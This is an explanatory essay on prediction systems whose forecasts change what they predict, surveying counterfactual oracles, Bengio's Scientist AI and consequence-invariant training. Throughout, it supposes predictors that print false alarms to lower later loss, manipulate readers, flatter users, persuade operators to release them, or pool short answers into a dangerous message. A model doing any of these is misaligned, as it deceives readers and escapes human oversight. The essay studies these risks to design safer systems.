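In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a machine whose makers want only accurate forecasts ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* identifies four problems in the story: self-fulfilling forecasts, a push towards a predictable world, rewards for causing surprises, and a machine that becomes strategic. Forecasts can fulfil themselves even if nobody chose them for that reason, as the newspaper's forecasts of bank runs did. The other three problems require further assumptions.

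The story illustrates the push towards predictability with George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which it calls "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". The example assumes that something compares whole futures by how predictable they are and picks outputs accordingly. Predictable futures can also be good, despite what the image suggests. A world where a vaccine has ended an epidemic is easy to forecast too. The difficulty is that a scoring rule gives both worlds a good score.

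Prediction markets can reward traders for causing surprises. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain minister resigns this month, and traders think this so unlikely that the contract costs 2 cents. Someone could buy 10,000 contracts for $200, forge a document that forces the minister out, and collect $10,000. Traders on PredictIt did something similar on a small scale when they made up polls to fool other traders and the press. The scheme works because a market pays people for knowing better than everyone else, and because traders can also influence the events they bet on. A lone predictor under a proper scoring rule has the opposite incentive, since it scores best on events that are nearly certain.

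John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor would not look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. The post illustrates this with a stock analyst who believes that a company will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, she realises that her column would make investors sell, so she looks for a different column that would still be true after people had read it. That search is an extra step that ordinary prediction doesn't include.

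Demski replied that the distinction is blurry. Suppose someone often does what the machine predicts and keeps asking it what he will do next. The first forecasts make his behaviour slightly more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make his behaviour even more regular. The machine's forecasts end up working well as suggestions, even though its training never compared forecasts by their effects.

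### Alice and Bob

The withdrawn argument about predictors and fixed points used a quarrel in an AI laboratory as its example. Alice and Bob suspect each other of plotting, and Bob asks the predictor what Alice will do. If it forecasts that she will denounce him in public, he spreads rumours about her and she does. If it forecasts that she will support him on an important issue, he tries to make peace and she supports him. The argument was that the predictor would give whichever forecast led to events that were easier to predict.

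Suppose Alice denounces Bob 95 per cent of the time after the hostile forecast and supports him 80 per cent of the time after the friendly one. If the predictor states these probabilities, its expected logarithmic loss is 0.20 for the hostile forecast and 0.50 for the friendly one. Given only these two options, a predictor that maximises its score would choose the hostile forecast and start a quarrel. If the two percentages were swapped, it would choose the friendly forecast.

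The example therefore relies on a method that compares the two futures. Gradient training on each outcome doesn't compare them, so it could settle on either forecast. The example also relies on Bob trusting the predictor. If he ignored it as unreliable, Alice would do whatever she was going to do anyway, and only one forecast would be accurate.

### A false alarm that pays for itself

Bob's forecast affects the event it describes. A predictor could also gain from a bad forecast that made later events easier to predict. Suppose a predictor writes hourly forecasts for a data centre in a log that engineers read. It estimates a 90 per cent chance that the cooling system will work normally for the next hour, but it prints 0.6 per cent. The cooling works normally, so the false alarm adds about 5 nats more to the predictor's loss than the honest forecast would have. A nat is the unit of logarithmic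 loss when the logarithms are natural.

The engineers, however, take the alarm seriously. They replace old equipment and put the computers on a fixed schedule, which makes the data centre easier to predict. The predictor's loss on each of the next 1,000 forecasts is 0.1 nat lower than it would have been, about the difference between assigning the actual outcome a probability of 60 per cent and 66 per cent. This reduces its loss by 100 nats in total, or 95 after subtracting the 5 nats it lost by raising the alarm. It makes up those 5 nats after 50 forecasts.

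Training reinforces the alarm only if it credits the alarm with enough of the later saving. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, which gives the reward at each step a fixed fraction of the weight given to the reward one step earlier.

| Discount factor | Saving credited to the alarm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the present forecast counts) | 0 nats | −5 nats |
| 0.9 | 0.9 nats | −4.1 nats |
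| 0.99 | 9.9 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 1 (every forecast counts equally) | 100 nats | 95 nats |

At a discount factor of about 0.98, the alarm's later benefits just offset its initial loss. The engineers' changes also have to last. If their benefit shrank by more than about 2 per cent with each forecast, it would never make up for that loss, even if every forecast counted equally.

False alarms of this kind can become a habit only under several conditions:

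- The engineers' reaction has to change the data that the developers use to score the predictor.
- The score has to cover a long enough period for the savings to exceed the cost.
- Some process, such as reinforcement learning, selection among versions or the predictor's own planning, has to favour the alarm because of those savings.
- The predictor needs a model of how engineers react, unless the selecting process tries so many odd outputs that it finds a useful one by luck.

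Pretraining doesn't meet these conditions, because the text already exists. But models do prepare for later words in another way, as *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". Training devotes some of the model's limited capacity to later words, which makes its prediction of the next word somewhat less accurate.

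In informal experiments, researchers removed this pressure to prepare from four models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. This barely hurt the smallest model but hurt larger ones more, which suggests that looking ahead helps more as models grow. But looking ahead in this way affects only the model's own later calculations, not the text it has to predict.

A capable predictor that cares only about its present score might still sound the alarm because, as Rubi and Johannes argued, if it helps later versions of itself, earlier versions have probably helped it. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same argument about agents that reason alike at every step.

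### Hypotheses that compete for weight

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses on the same data, so a hypothesis gains weight by influencing the data only if the influence improves its predictions more than its rivals'. Suppose the data centre's predictor is a Bayesian learner and one of its hypotheses is responsible for the false alarm. The engineers' changes make the data centre easier to predict for every hypothesis, so the rivals save the same 100 nats without losing 5 nats on the false alarm. The hypothesis's weight relative to a rival that made the honest forecast falls to 0.7 per cent of what it was.

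A hypothesis, like the trader with the forged document, gains more from events that only it predicts. Suppose it also writes a message in the log that leads the engineers to restart the computers on an irregular list of days. Each day the other hypotheses assign a probability of 50 per cent to what happens and it assigns 99 per cent, so it gains 0.68 nats a day on them and makes up for the false alarm in eight days. Bayes' rule would therefore give it more weight for making the data centre harder for the other hypotheses to predict, even if the learner's overall forecasts got worse in the meantime.

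In the mathematics, though, a hypothesis only assigns probabilities. The example works only if the learner's hypotheses are programs that also produce text and engineers read the text from the most probable ones. Without that text, a hypothesis can still affect readers through the published forecast, but only in proportion to its weight.

Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on John_Maxwell's post, described a more deliberate version, in which some hypotheses might contain a model of an intelligent agent with its own goals. The agent could forecast accurately for a long time to gain weight for its hypothesis, then make one forecast designed to have an irreversible effect. Bayes' rule would reduce the hypothesis's weight if that forecast proved wrong, though perhaps too late, and would increase it further if the forecast fulfilled itself.

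Accuracy alone wouldn't give such a hypothesis an advantage over an honest one that made the same forecasts. The honest hypothesis normally starts with more weight because it is simpler, as it doesn't have to describe an agent. If it starts with 1,000 times as much weight, it still has 1,000 times as much after any number of identical forecasts. If the honest hypothesis then gives a bank run a 10 per cent chance and the agent hypothesis gives it 99 per cent, their weighted average is 10.1 per cent, and depositors would hardly notice the difference.

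The agent would have more influence if the learner picked one hypothesis at random, according to weight, and published its forecast. The learner would then publish the agent's 99 per cent forecast about once in 1,000 times. If the run happened, the ratio would shrink to about 100 to 1, and if it didn't, the ratio would grow to 90,000 to 1. The earlier bound on a Bayesian learner's total loss also limits how often the agent could mislead it. The earlier figure of 6.93 nats allows only one mistake of 5 nats. But the bound applies only to lost accuracy and doesn't limit the harm from a mistake, and Kosoy's agent needs only one forecast to achieve its aim.

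This reply assumes that the learner's list includes a good honest hypothesis and that the agent's hypothesis is more complicated. Kosoy cites an argument by Paul Christiano that challenges the second assumption. A fairly short program might describe a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and use the simulation to manipulate predictors inside it. This would work only on a predictor powerful enough to figure out what those inhabitants wanted it to say.

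It is also unclear how much of this applies to neural networks, since gradient descent adjusts a single network rather than weighing competing hypotheses. Some researchers think a large network contains many small subnetworks and that training mostly strengthens the useful ones. If so, the subnetworks might compete as hypotheses do. But gradient descent strengthens a subnetwork only for effects that appear in the training calculation, which doesn't include an engineer's reaction to a log.

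### How strongly text moves its readers

The stories also depend on readers reacting strongly enough. The most extreme version is in the withdrawn argument, which involves a speech that makes everyone who hears it repeat it and then behave very predictably. Its author was not sure that such a speech exists.

Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive, but not to that degree. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI, and then rate their agreement again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

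The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

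These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a single number in a log. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later. An output that has to make up for its initial loss over 1,000 later predictions needs a more lasting reaction, such as the replacement of equipment. However, people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so they might not notice when a system was choosing its claims for their effect.

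*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a test of covert persuasion on 3,160 people who used a custom-built chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' opinions of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers counted answers about a $1,500 monthly income as votes, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

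Forty per cent of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for the arguments. This doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on those who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

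A predictor that had to hide its influence in answers about other subjects would face the same obstacles, but a forecaster asked about an election would not, because readers already want to hear about the subject. Westwood and colleagues varied the forecasts in a turnout game, which is closer to the election case, and a probability alone changed what some players did.

In both persuasion studies, the researchers told the AI to persuade, so the results show how readers respond to persuasive text, but not whether a system trained only to predict would choose outputs to produce that response.

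### Looking for steering in pure predictors

A model that had only been pretrained would show clear evidence of steering if it gave a worse prediction because of how readers would react to it. No one seems to have published a demonstration of this, though researchers have proposed related tests.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* suggests giving language models the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used, where cooperating slightly lowers the reward in the current round but raises it by more in the next. Telling the model what its goal is would be difficult. If researchers state the goal in a prompt, the result may depend on the wording. They could instead train the model to maximise only its immediate reward, and persistent cooperation would then be more worrying. Even so, the model might cooperate because people in its training text do, so the post's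 discussion suggests testing it on material very unlike that text, perhaps in an invented language.

Imitation also makes persuasive text hard to interpret. A model that continues a swindler's letter will write persuasively because swindlers do. The letter may fool a reader even if its words weren't selected for their effect on the model's score. Hubinger and colleagues similarly say that their ideal predictor would never take over resources to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

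A narrower test checks whether a model will accept a less accurate prediction now to avoid a worse one later. *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* asks a model to choose between two neutral labels, such as "A" and "B", one of which stands for an offensive phrase. Some prompts imply that the model will then have to write out the phrase, and others don't. If the model avoids the offensive option more often with the first kind of prompt, it may be taking its later output into account.

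Murphy and a co-author expect to find this in models fine-tuned on human feedback, because that training scores whole replies rather than single words. Finding it would show that the model plans within a reply, but not that it is trying to affect its reader.

### Sycophancy

The closest documented behaviour is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it praised even bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

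Sycophancy passes the test that Kenton and colleagues propose for steering, because the same training would produce a blunter chatbot if users gave higher ratings to blunt replies. But the chatbot is rewarded for the user's approval, which it can get with a single reply and without making anything easier to predict. Some sycophancy may also come from imitation, since people often agree with each other in the text that models learn from.

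Rewarding accuracy would usually discourage flattery. Suppose someone asks whether her new restaurant will survive its first three years, and the model's best estimate is 30 per cent. A forecast of 80 per cent may earn a better rating from her, but it raises the model's expected logarithmic loss from 0.61 to 1.19. The exception is a flattering forecast that makes itself accurate. If a forecast of 80 per cent encouraged her and her investors enough to give the restaurant an 80 per cent chance, the expected loss would be only 0.50, and a predictor that minimised expected loss would choose that forecast over the honest 30 per cent.

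## Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

A predictor can't raise its score by influencing readers if the score depends only on answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this idea in a design they call the counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecasts.

### Hiding a few answers at random

A newspaper that wanted a counterfactual forecast of a bank run would proceed as follows.

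1. The newspaper asks for the probability of a run, and the oracle produces an answer, p.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer, say with a probability of 1 per cent.
3. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero whatever the answer was, and its operators shut it down. Only then does the newspaper read and publish p.
4. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see whether the bank suffers a run, then scores p with a proper scoring rule.

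The expected reward is 0.01 × S(p, q₀), where q₀ is the chance of a run when nobody sees the answer. Unlike f(p), q₀ doesn't depend on p, so the assumption behind proper scoring rules holds again and the best answer is p = q₀.

In the simple bank example, f(p) = 0.05 + 0.6p and the probability of a run with no forecast is 5 per cent. An oracle scored after publication does best by announcing zero, but the counterfactual oracle does best by answering 5 per cent. The bank with three fixed points also has a single probability of a run when no forecast appears, so the counterfactual oracle no longer has several correct answers to choose from.

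Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. In their design, the oracle's reward is fixed at zero before anyone reads such an answer, so the oracle gains nothing by giving it. This works only if the oracle is myopic and can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

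*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The answer affects the first world, but the reward comes only from the second, so the answer can't affect the reward by influencing its readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. With the forecasts hidden, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw a forecast, the company earned 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, it forecast a profit of 6 for one company, which earned 7.8 after people read the forecast. The only published forecast that would have been correct for that company was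 10.5.

People can only ask questions whose answers the automatic system can score when nobody has read them. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they have to test the treatment whenever the device hides the answer. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong suggested a similar approach to choosing which research team to fund. The funders promise that if they don't see the answer, they will fund two teams at random and compare them after a year. They ask which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival.

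### A short list of answers

People read every answer from Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth" oracle, but the oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and neither is likely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. For longer lists, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

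A short list of allowed answers limits persuasion but doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose the newspaper lets an oracle choose only between 10 and 90 per cent as the chance of a run on the bank with three fixed points. The answer carries only one bit, but it determines whether about 10 or 90 in every 100 such banks suffer runs. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers.

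Combining several short answers can also defeat the limit. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs 10 bits. They could ask each of two oracles for half the answer. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain if that message persuaded people to release them.

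### Ignoring consequences

Rubi and Johannes call a predictor consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing the answer. The term describes how the predictor chooses, whereas "counterfactual" describes the world it forecasts. The table shows how the two can combine in the simple bank example.

| | Ignores the effects of its answer | Takes the effects into account |
|---|---|---|
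| **Forecasts a world where nobody reads the answer** | 5% | 5%, or another number if that would bring easier questions later |
| **Forecasts the real world** | 8% or 12.5%, depending on how it models the published forecast | 0%, if it maximises its score |

The top right combination shows why asking about a counterfactual world doesn't guarantee safety. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person whose friends ask whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. She knows the fight is fictional, but she may still pick the answer that will impress them. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind.

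A consequence-blind predictor of the real world has a different problem, because that world contains a machine that publishes forecasts. If the predictor models the machine accurately, it has to model the machine's own model of the machine, and so on, until it reaches the fixed point of 12.5 per cent. If there were several fixed points, it is unclear which one the predictor would reach. The predictor could avoid the loop by modelling a simpler machine instead. If that machine always printed 5 per cent, the predictor's forecast would be f(0.05), or 8 per cent.

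Developers could produce counterfactual forecasts by training the predictor on hidden answers, or by giving it a model of the world in which nobody reads its answers. Rubi and Johannes think the training is much easier, but the predictor could still have information about its readers. Removing that information would be safer but difficult, since the predictor might infer it again from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

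Hubinger and colleagues add that consequence-blindness is hard to define completely. An answer can affect its own accuracy through the people who read it or through other AI systems that try to predict it. It can also change how many questions people ask next. The researchers don't know whether ordinary training would favour a predictor that ignores all these effects, or how to make such a predictor more likely.

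### A predictor with no concept of itself

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed a predictor that would never reason about its own output because its model of the world would contain no "me". People would ask it for the least improbable scenario in which somebody cures cancer within ten years, then try the treatment described in that scenario.

A success would complicate the next question, because once newspapers had reported the cure, the most likely way to cure Alzheimer's disease might be for people to ask the predictor again. The predictor would then have to predict what a machine like itself would answer. Byrnes suggested asking instead for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

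One commenter agreed that such a predictor would probably be safe but argued that nobody knows how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict it better by accounting for its own effects, so training might produce the self-knowledge that Byrnes wanted to exclude. Byrnes acknowledged that his arguments weren't conclusive and withdrew one of his examples.

Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes replaced self-awareness with a narrower test. A predictor fails if any step of its computation becomes more likely because of the effects that step is expected to have outside the computation. It could pass even with a detailed model of its own workings. Byrnes also favoured training only on outcomes that are already fixed when the predictor guesses them, as in language model pretraining. He thought this might be safer than a counterfactual oracle,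 whose hidden answers could still influence the world through a side channel.

People can undermine this kind of training by acting on the predictor's guesses. In one of Byrnes's examples, a predictor learns from share prices while traders secretly watch its predictions. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of a rise therefore come true more often, and it gradually stops predicting falls. Byrnes suggests leaving the predictor alone while it learns, not acting on its guesses, or including what the traders saw in its data.

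In a later note on *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes wrote that he was no longer excited about this direction. He had come to think that general AI would probably also need reinforcement learning, so a safe predictor would be only one part of a system that could still be dangerous.

### Hidden answers that leak

When the random device hides an answer, the editor still wants a forecast and may ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. If the editor keeps asking new copies of the oracle until the device lets an answer through, depositors read a later copy's answer whenever an earlier one is hidden. If every copy gives the same answer p, the chance of a run in the scored cases is then f(p), not 5 per cent, and the only consistent answer is the fixed point of 12.5 per cent.

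Asking just once more also changes the result. The second oracle's best answer is 5 per cent, because depositors see no forecast if the device hides that answer too. But the first oracle's best answer is now about 8 per cent, because if the device hides it, depositors will almost certainly read the second oracle's forecast.

Rubi and Johannes expect people to ask important questions repeatedly, perhaps in different words. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows the operators to ask several questions together and hide all the answers at once, which helps with related questions that the operators foresee. If they did not foresee a question, they would have to wait until the outcome was known before asking again, which would be hardest when the question was urgent.

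A leak through a log would have a similar effect, and even a partial leak would give the oracle some incentive to calm depositors. Suppose one hidden answer in ten reaches depositors because an engineer reads the log. The average chance of a run in the scored cases is then 0.05 + 0.06p. Under the quadratic rule, the oracle gets its best expected score by answering 2.3 per cent, although about 5.1 per cent of the banks in those cases will suffer runs.

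### Other oracles

Hiding one oracle's answers doesn't help much if people can read another's. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle and a separate random device that hides 1 per cent of its answers. Depositors who can see only one forecast react to that one. When the first newspaper's device hides an answer, there is still a 99 per cent chance that depositors will read the other newspaper's forecast. If both oracles give the same answer p, the best answer satisfies

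p = 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × (0.05 + 0.6p),

which gives 12.3 per cent, almost the same as the fixed point. With the other bank-run function, the two oracles could settle near 10 per cent or near 90. Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem with two AI companies that both forecast semiconductor prices.

If the newspapers shared one random device, they would hide both answers together, and the best answer for each oracle would again be 5 per cent. Competing companies would have to agree to this and tell each other which questions they were asking.

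An oracle could instead forecast a world in which it didn't exist. But people in that world would still want an answer, so they would probably build another oracle, and the forecast would have to include that oracle's influence. Rubi and Johannes consider a world where nobody can build oracles at all. Such a world might produce useful research, but it would be a poor guide to policy on AI. Developers also couldn't train an oracle on outcomes from that world, since no random device can produce them. The stand-in that always prints 5 per cent is one compromise, because it takes the missing oracle's place and so removes the reason to build another.

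Hubinger and colleagues considered how to get counterfactual forecasts from a language model through its prompt. The prompt would describe people who had agreed to ignore the model's output if a random number generator produced a certain number, and would then state that the number had come up. But the model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having tampered with the generator than to the number having come up by chance. Even if the model treated the number as random, other AI systems might predict what its output would have been and tell people. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the prompt probably has to describe a world without powerful AI.

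They also suggest asking only about the past, which no forecast can change. The model could predict what happened between the end of its training data and its own construction. But that period may be short, and the model might not be sure when it was built. Prompts describing an alternative history would allow longer periods, but the model might keep returning to the events it already knows about.

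### Learning from one answer in a hundred

If the device hides 1 per cent of answers, a newspaper that asks 10,000 questions gets only 100 scored ones. If the oracle has to learn the 5 per cent chance of a run from these cases alone, the standard error of its estimate is about 2.2 percentage points. Learning from all 10,000 would reduce that to 0.22 points. To get the same precision from hidden answers, the newspaper would have to ask a million questions.

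The oracle could learn faster by first training on records of banks from before the newspaper published any forecasts, then using the hidden answers to correct for later changes. The hidden answers can also distinguish the three rules that fit the old records equally well. For a new question, the oracle must answer before the device decides whether to hide the answer. It answers 5 per cent if it reports the chance of a run without a forecast, 12.5 per cent if it reports the chance after publication, and 0 if it maximises its published score. If the answer is then hidden, the chance of a run is 5 per cent, so only the first rule is right. A hundred scored cases with hidden answers would typically favour the first rule over the second by about 25 to 1. There is also a 99 per cent chance that at least one of those banks would suffer a run, which would contradict the third rule's forecast of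 0.

Hiding more answers would speed up learning, but more people would go without a forecast. At the rate seen in the trial of AI warnings about patients' risk of death, hiding 1 per cent of the reports on 100,000 patients would lead to about seven more deaths than hiding none.

### When the unread forecast is useful

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle answers the wrong question. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, and anyone who asks the question intending to read the answer knows it beforehand. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. The chance is 40 per cent if the oracle gives no answer. But if it announces 40 per cent, the investors and the founder react, and the chance falls to 31 per cent. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once people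 have read the answer, as Bengio and colleagues do with their disinterested predictor. If several values would each be correct once announced, he prefers to report a set of values.

The objection is strongest for someone like the founder, who wants to know what will actually happen after she and others have read the forecast. It doesn't apply when readers can't affect the outcome, as with rain, because the counterfactual and ordinary answers are then the same.

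The counterfactual answer can be more useful than an accurate one when it warns of something people can prevent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because somebody acted on them. Suppose an epidemic will kill 10,000 people if officials receive no forecast, and officials who read a forecast prevent nine deaths for every ten it contains. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 10,000 deaths, and 1,000 people die. The only forecast that would still be correct after officials read it is about 5,260 deaths, and about that many people would die. Officials who understand that 10,000 is the number of deaths expected without a forecast can also compare it with the cost of acting.

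The paper proposes a variant that hides the answers only in the model the oracle uses for planning. People could then still receive real warnings, but the quality of the answers would be limited by how well the model represents a world where nobody had read them.

Counterfactual answers can also be useful when people want a piece of work rather than a probability. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed asking which posts would be the best on an AI safety forum over some future period if nobody saw the oracle's answer. A good argument in one of those posts would still be good if people read it early, even though its author might then write something else. Another entrant proposed asking for the message he would send back to himself after a week without the oracle's answer.

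That entrant then noticed that a hostile AI could exploit his proposal. If one took over during the week without an answer, it could write the message, and an accurate oracle would pass it to people in the present. Short forecasts reduce the risk, but people could still relay a message from further ahead by asking a new oracle each week. A partial remedy from the discussion is to stop using week-long oracles for a week whenever the device hides an answer. That would prevent the relay, but a hostile AI that appeared within the same week could still send a message.

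## Treating the answer as an intervention

A forecast made as if nobody will read it can mislead its readers. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that forecasts what will happen once people have its answer, but whose training never rewards it for bringing about one outcome rather than another. It is the central part of the Scientist AI, a planned system that Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing.

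### Separating the forecast from its release

Training uses a fixed dataset, Dₙ, of n records, which software first sorts into facts and reports. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts, and almost everything else is stored as a report of who said what. If a newspaper wrote that a bank was insolvent, the dataset records that the newspaper wrote it, and the predictor has to infer whether it was true. The sorting is meant to keep the predictor from imitating people, including their aims and their flattery.

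The predictor learns to give a statement y in a context x a probability Q(y | x) close to the Bayesian posterior Pₙ(y | x), which is a broad prior P₀ conditioned on Dₙ. The training loss J reaches zero only if Q matches the posterior on every question.

The released answer, the number that people eventually read, is a separate variable that the predictor treats as set from outside. People can therefore ask for the chance of a bank run if the newspaper prints 30 per cent, or any other figure. In the simple bank example, a well-trained predictor would give Q(run | do(answer = q)) = 0.05 + 0.6q for every q. As in Ortega and colleagues' rule for interventions, a release can change the predictor's probabilities for later events but not for earlier ones. Nothing that happens after a release feeds back into the training run that produced the predictor.

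The dataset therefore has to show how people react to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small cases in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the data. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the project, describes answering such what-if questions accurately as an open problem. The forum critique *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that no amount of passive data reveals causes without causal assumptions or experiments.

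### Who chooses among consistent answers

Code outside the predictor, called the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a number q that the predictor would still endorse after taking the release into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

This is the fixed-point condition f(q) = q with the predictor's beliefs in place of the true reaction function. The difference matters when the predictor is unsure how people will react. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely given its data. Either depositors ignore forecasts and 10 per cent of banks suffer runs whatever the newspaper prints, or depositors react according to the curve with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If the newspaper prints 90 per cent, the predictor averages 10 and 90 and expects a run with a probability of 50 per cent, so 90 per cent fails the condition. Only 10 per cent satisfies it, even if the second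 hypothesis is true.

If the predictor knows the curve, all three answers satisfy the condition and the scaffold has to pick one. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit, and they let it prefer the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If the designers count a bank run as harm, the scaffold releases 10 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues mention picking the answer that commits least about the future, a rule that ignores consequences. If that means the forecast nearest to 50 per cent, the scaffold releases 60 per cent, and about 60 in every 100 banks suffer runs instead of about 10.

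Releasing 10 per cent because it leads to fewer runs is steering, although people wrote the rule and can inspect it. The rule also requires them to define harm, which oracles were supposed to make unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. They say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization would arguably solve alignment by itself, and that their design needs only an imperfect one because the definition affects the scaffold and not the predictor's training.

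Sometimes no answer satisfies the condition, as with the school that gives a tutor to every student whose forecast is below 60 per cent. The scaffold may then release the answer that comes closest. A student with a forecast of 60 per cent gets no tutor and has a 50 per cent chance of graduating, so the forecast is wrong by 10 points. A student with a forecast of 59.9 per cent gets a tutor and has an 80 per cent chance, so the forecast is wrong by about 20 points. A scaffold that minimised the error would announce 60 per cent for everybody, and no one would get a tutor.

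### Training that takes no account of consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares a predictor that makes its own forecasts come true to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the match. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove the reward for doing this. No part of the training may favour a predictor because of the actual or expected effects of releasing its answers, so developers also can't choose among saved versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release. They may still train the predictor to forecast the effects of its answers, as long as they score those forecasts only by how well they match the posterior.

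The formal definition uses relabellings of possible worlds. A permitted relabelling, σ, pairs worlds off one to one, leaves the past alone and preserves every probability in the prior. An example is to swap heads and tails for a fair coin that somebody will toss next year. Let σQ be the predictor that answers the relabelled version of each question, so that (σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx). Training is consequence-invariant if, for every permitted σ,

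- J(σQ) = J(Q), and
- ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) is the probability that a training step turns the predictor Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ.

An invariant loss can't contain a preference for heads, because it gives each predictor the same score after heads and tails are swapped throughout. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, and a loss gives the first a better score because releasing its answers would make heads more likely. After the swap, the same preference would give the second a better score, so the loss would not be invariant.

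The posterior passes the test because it depends only on the prior and past data, and σ changes neither. Bengio and colleagues don't require every predictor to pass during training, since a new network starts with random errors that favour heads on some questions and tails on others.

### A random walk that follows its forecasts

One of the paper's examples is a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right in each round. Before each step, the predictor outputs q, its forecast probability of a step to the right. The true probability of that step is then q, kept between 25 and 75 per cent. Every forecast between 25 and 75 per cent is therefore a fixed point, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another.

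A predictor could use this freedom to move the counter to 10. It would forecast 75 per cent whenever the counter was to the left of 10, 25 per cent whenever it was to the right, and 50 per cent at 10. Every forecast would be correct. The counter would reach 10 after 20 steps on average, and in the long run it would spend 93 per cent of its time within two steps of 10.

The relevant relabelling swaps left and right. It flips the random bits that decide each step and replaces every released forecast q with 1 − q. (This preserves the prior only if the prior treats q and 1 − q alike, which the example assumes.) If z is the counter's position, an invariant predictor must satisfy

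Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

Let b(z) = Q(right | z) − ½ be the pull to the right. The condition becomes b(−z) = −b(z), so the pull at −5 must be the negative of the pull at 5, and the pull at 0 must be zero.

| What the predictor does | Pull at 5 | Pull at −5 | Does the symmetry allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives the counter to 10 | +0.25 | +0.25 | No |
| Always pushes right | +0.25 | +0.25 | No |
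| Holds the counter near 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | Yes |
| Drives it to 10 from the right half and to −10 from the left half | +0.25 | −0.25 | Yes |

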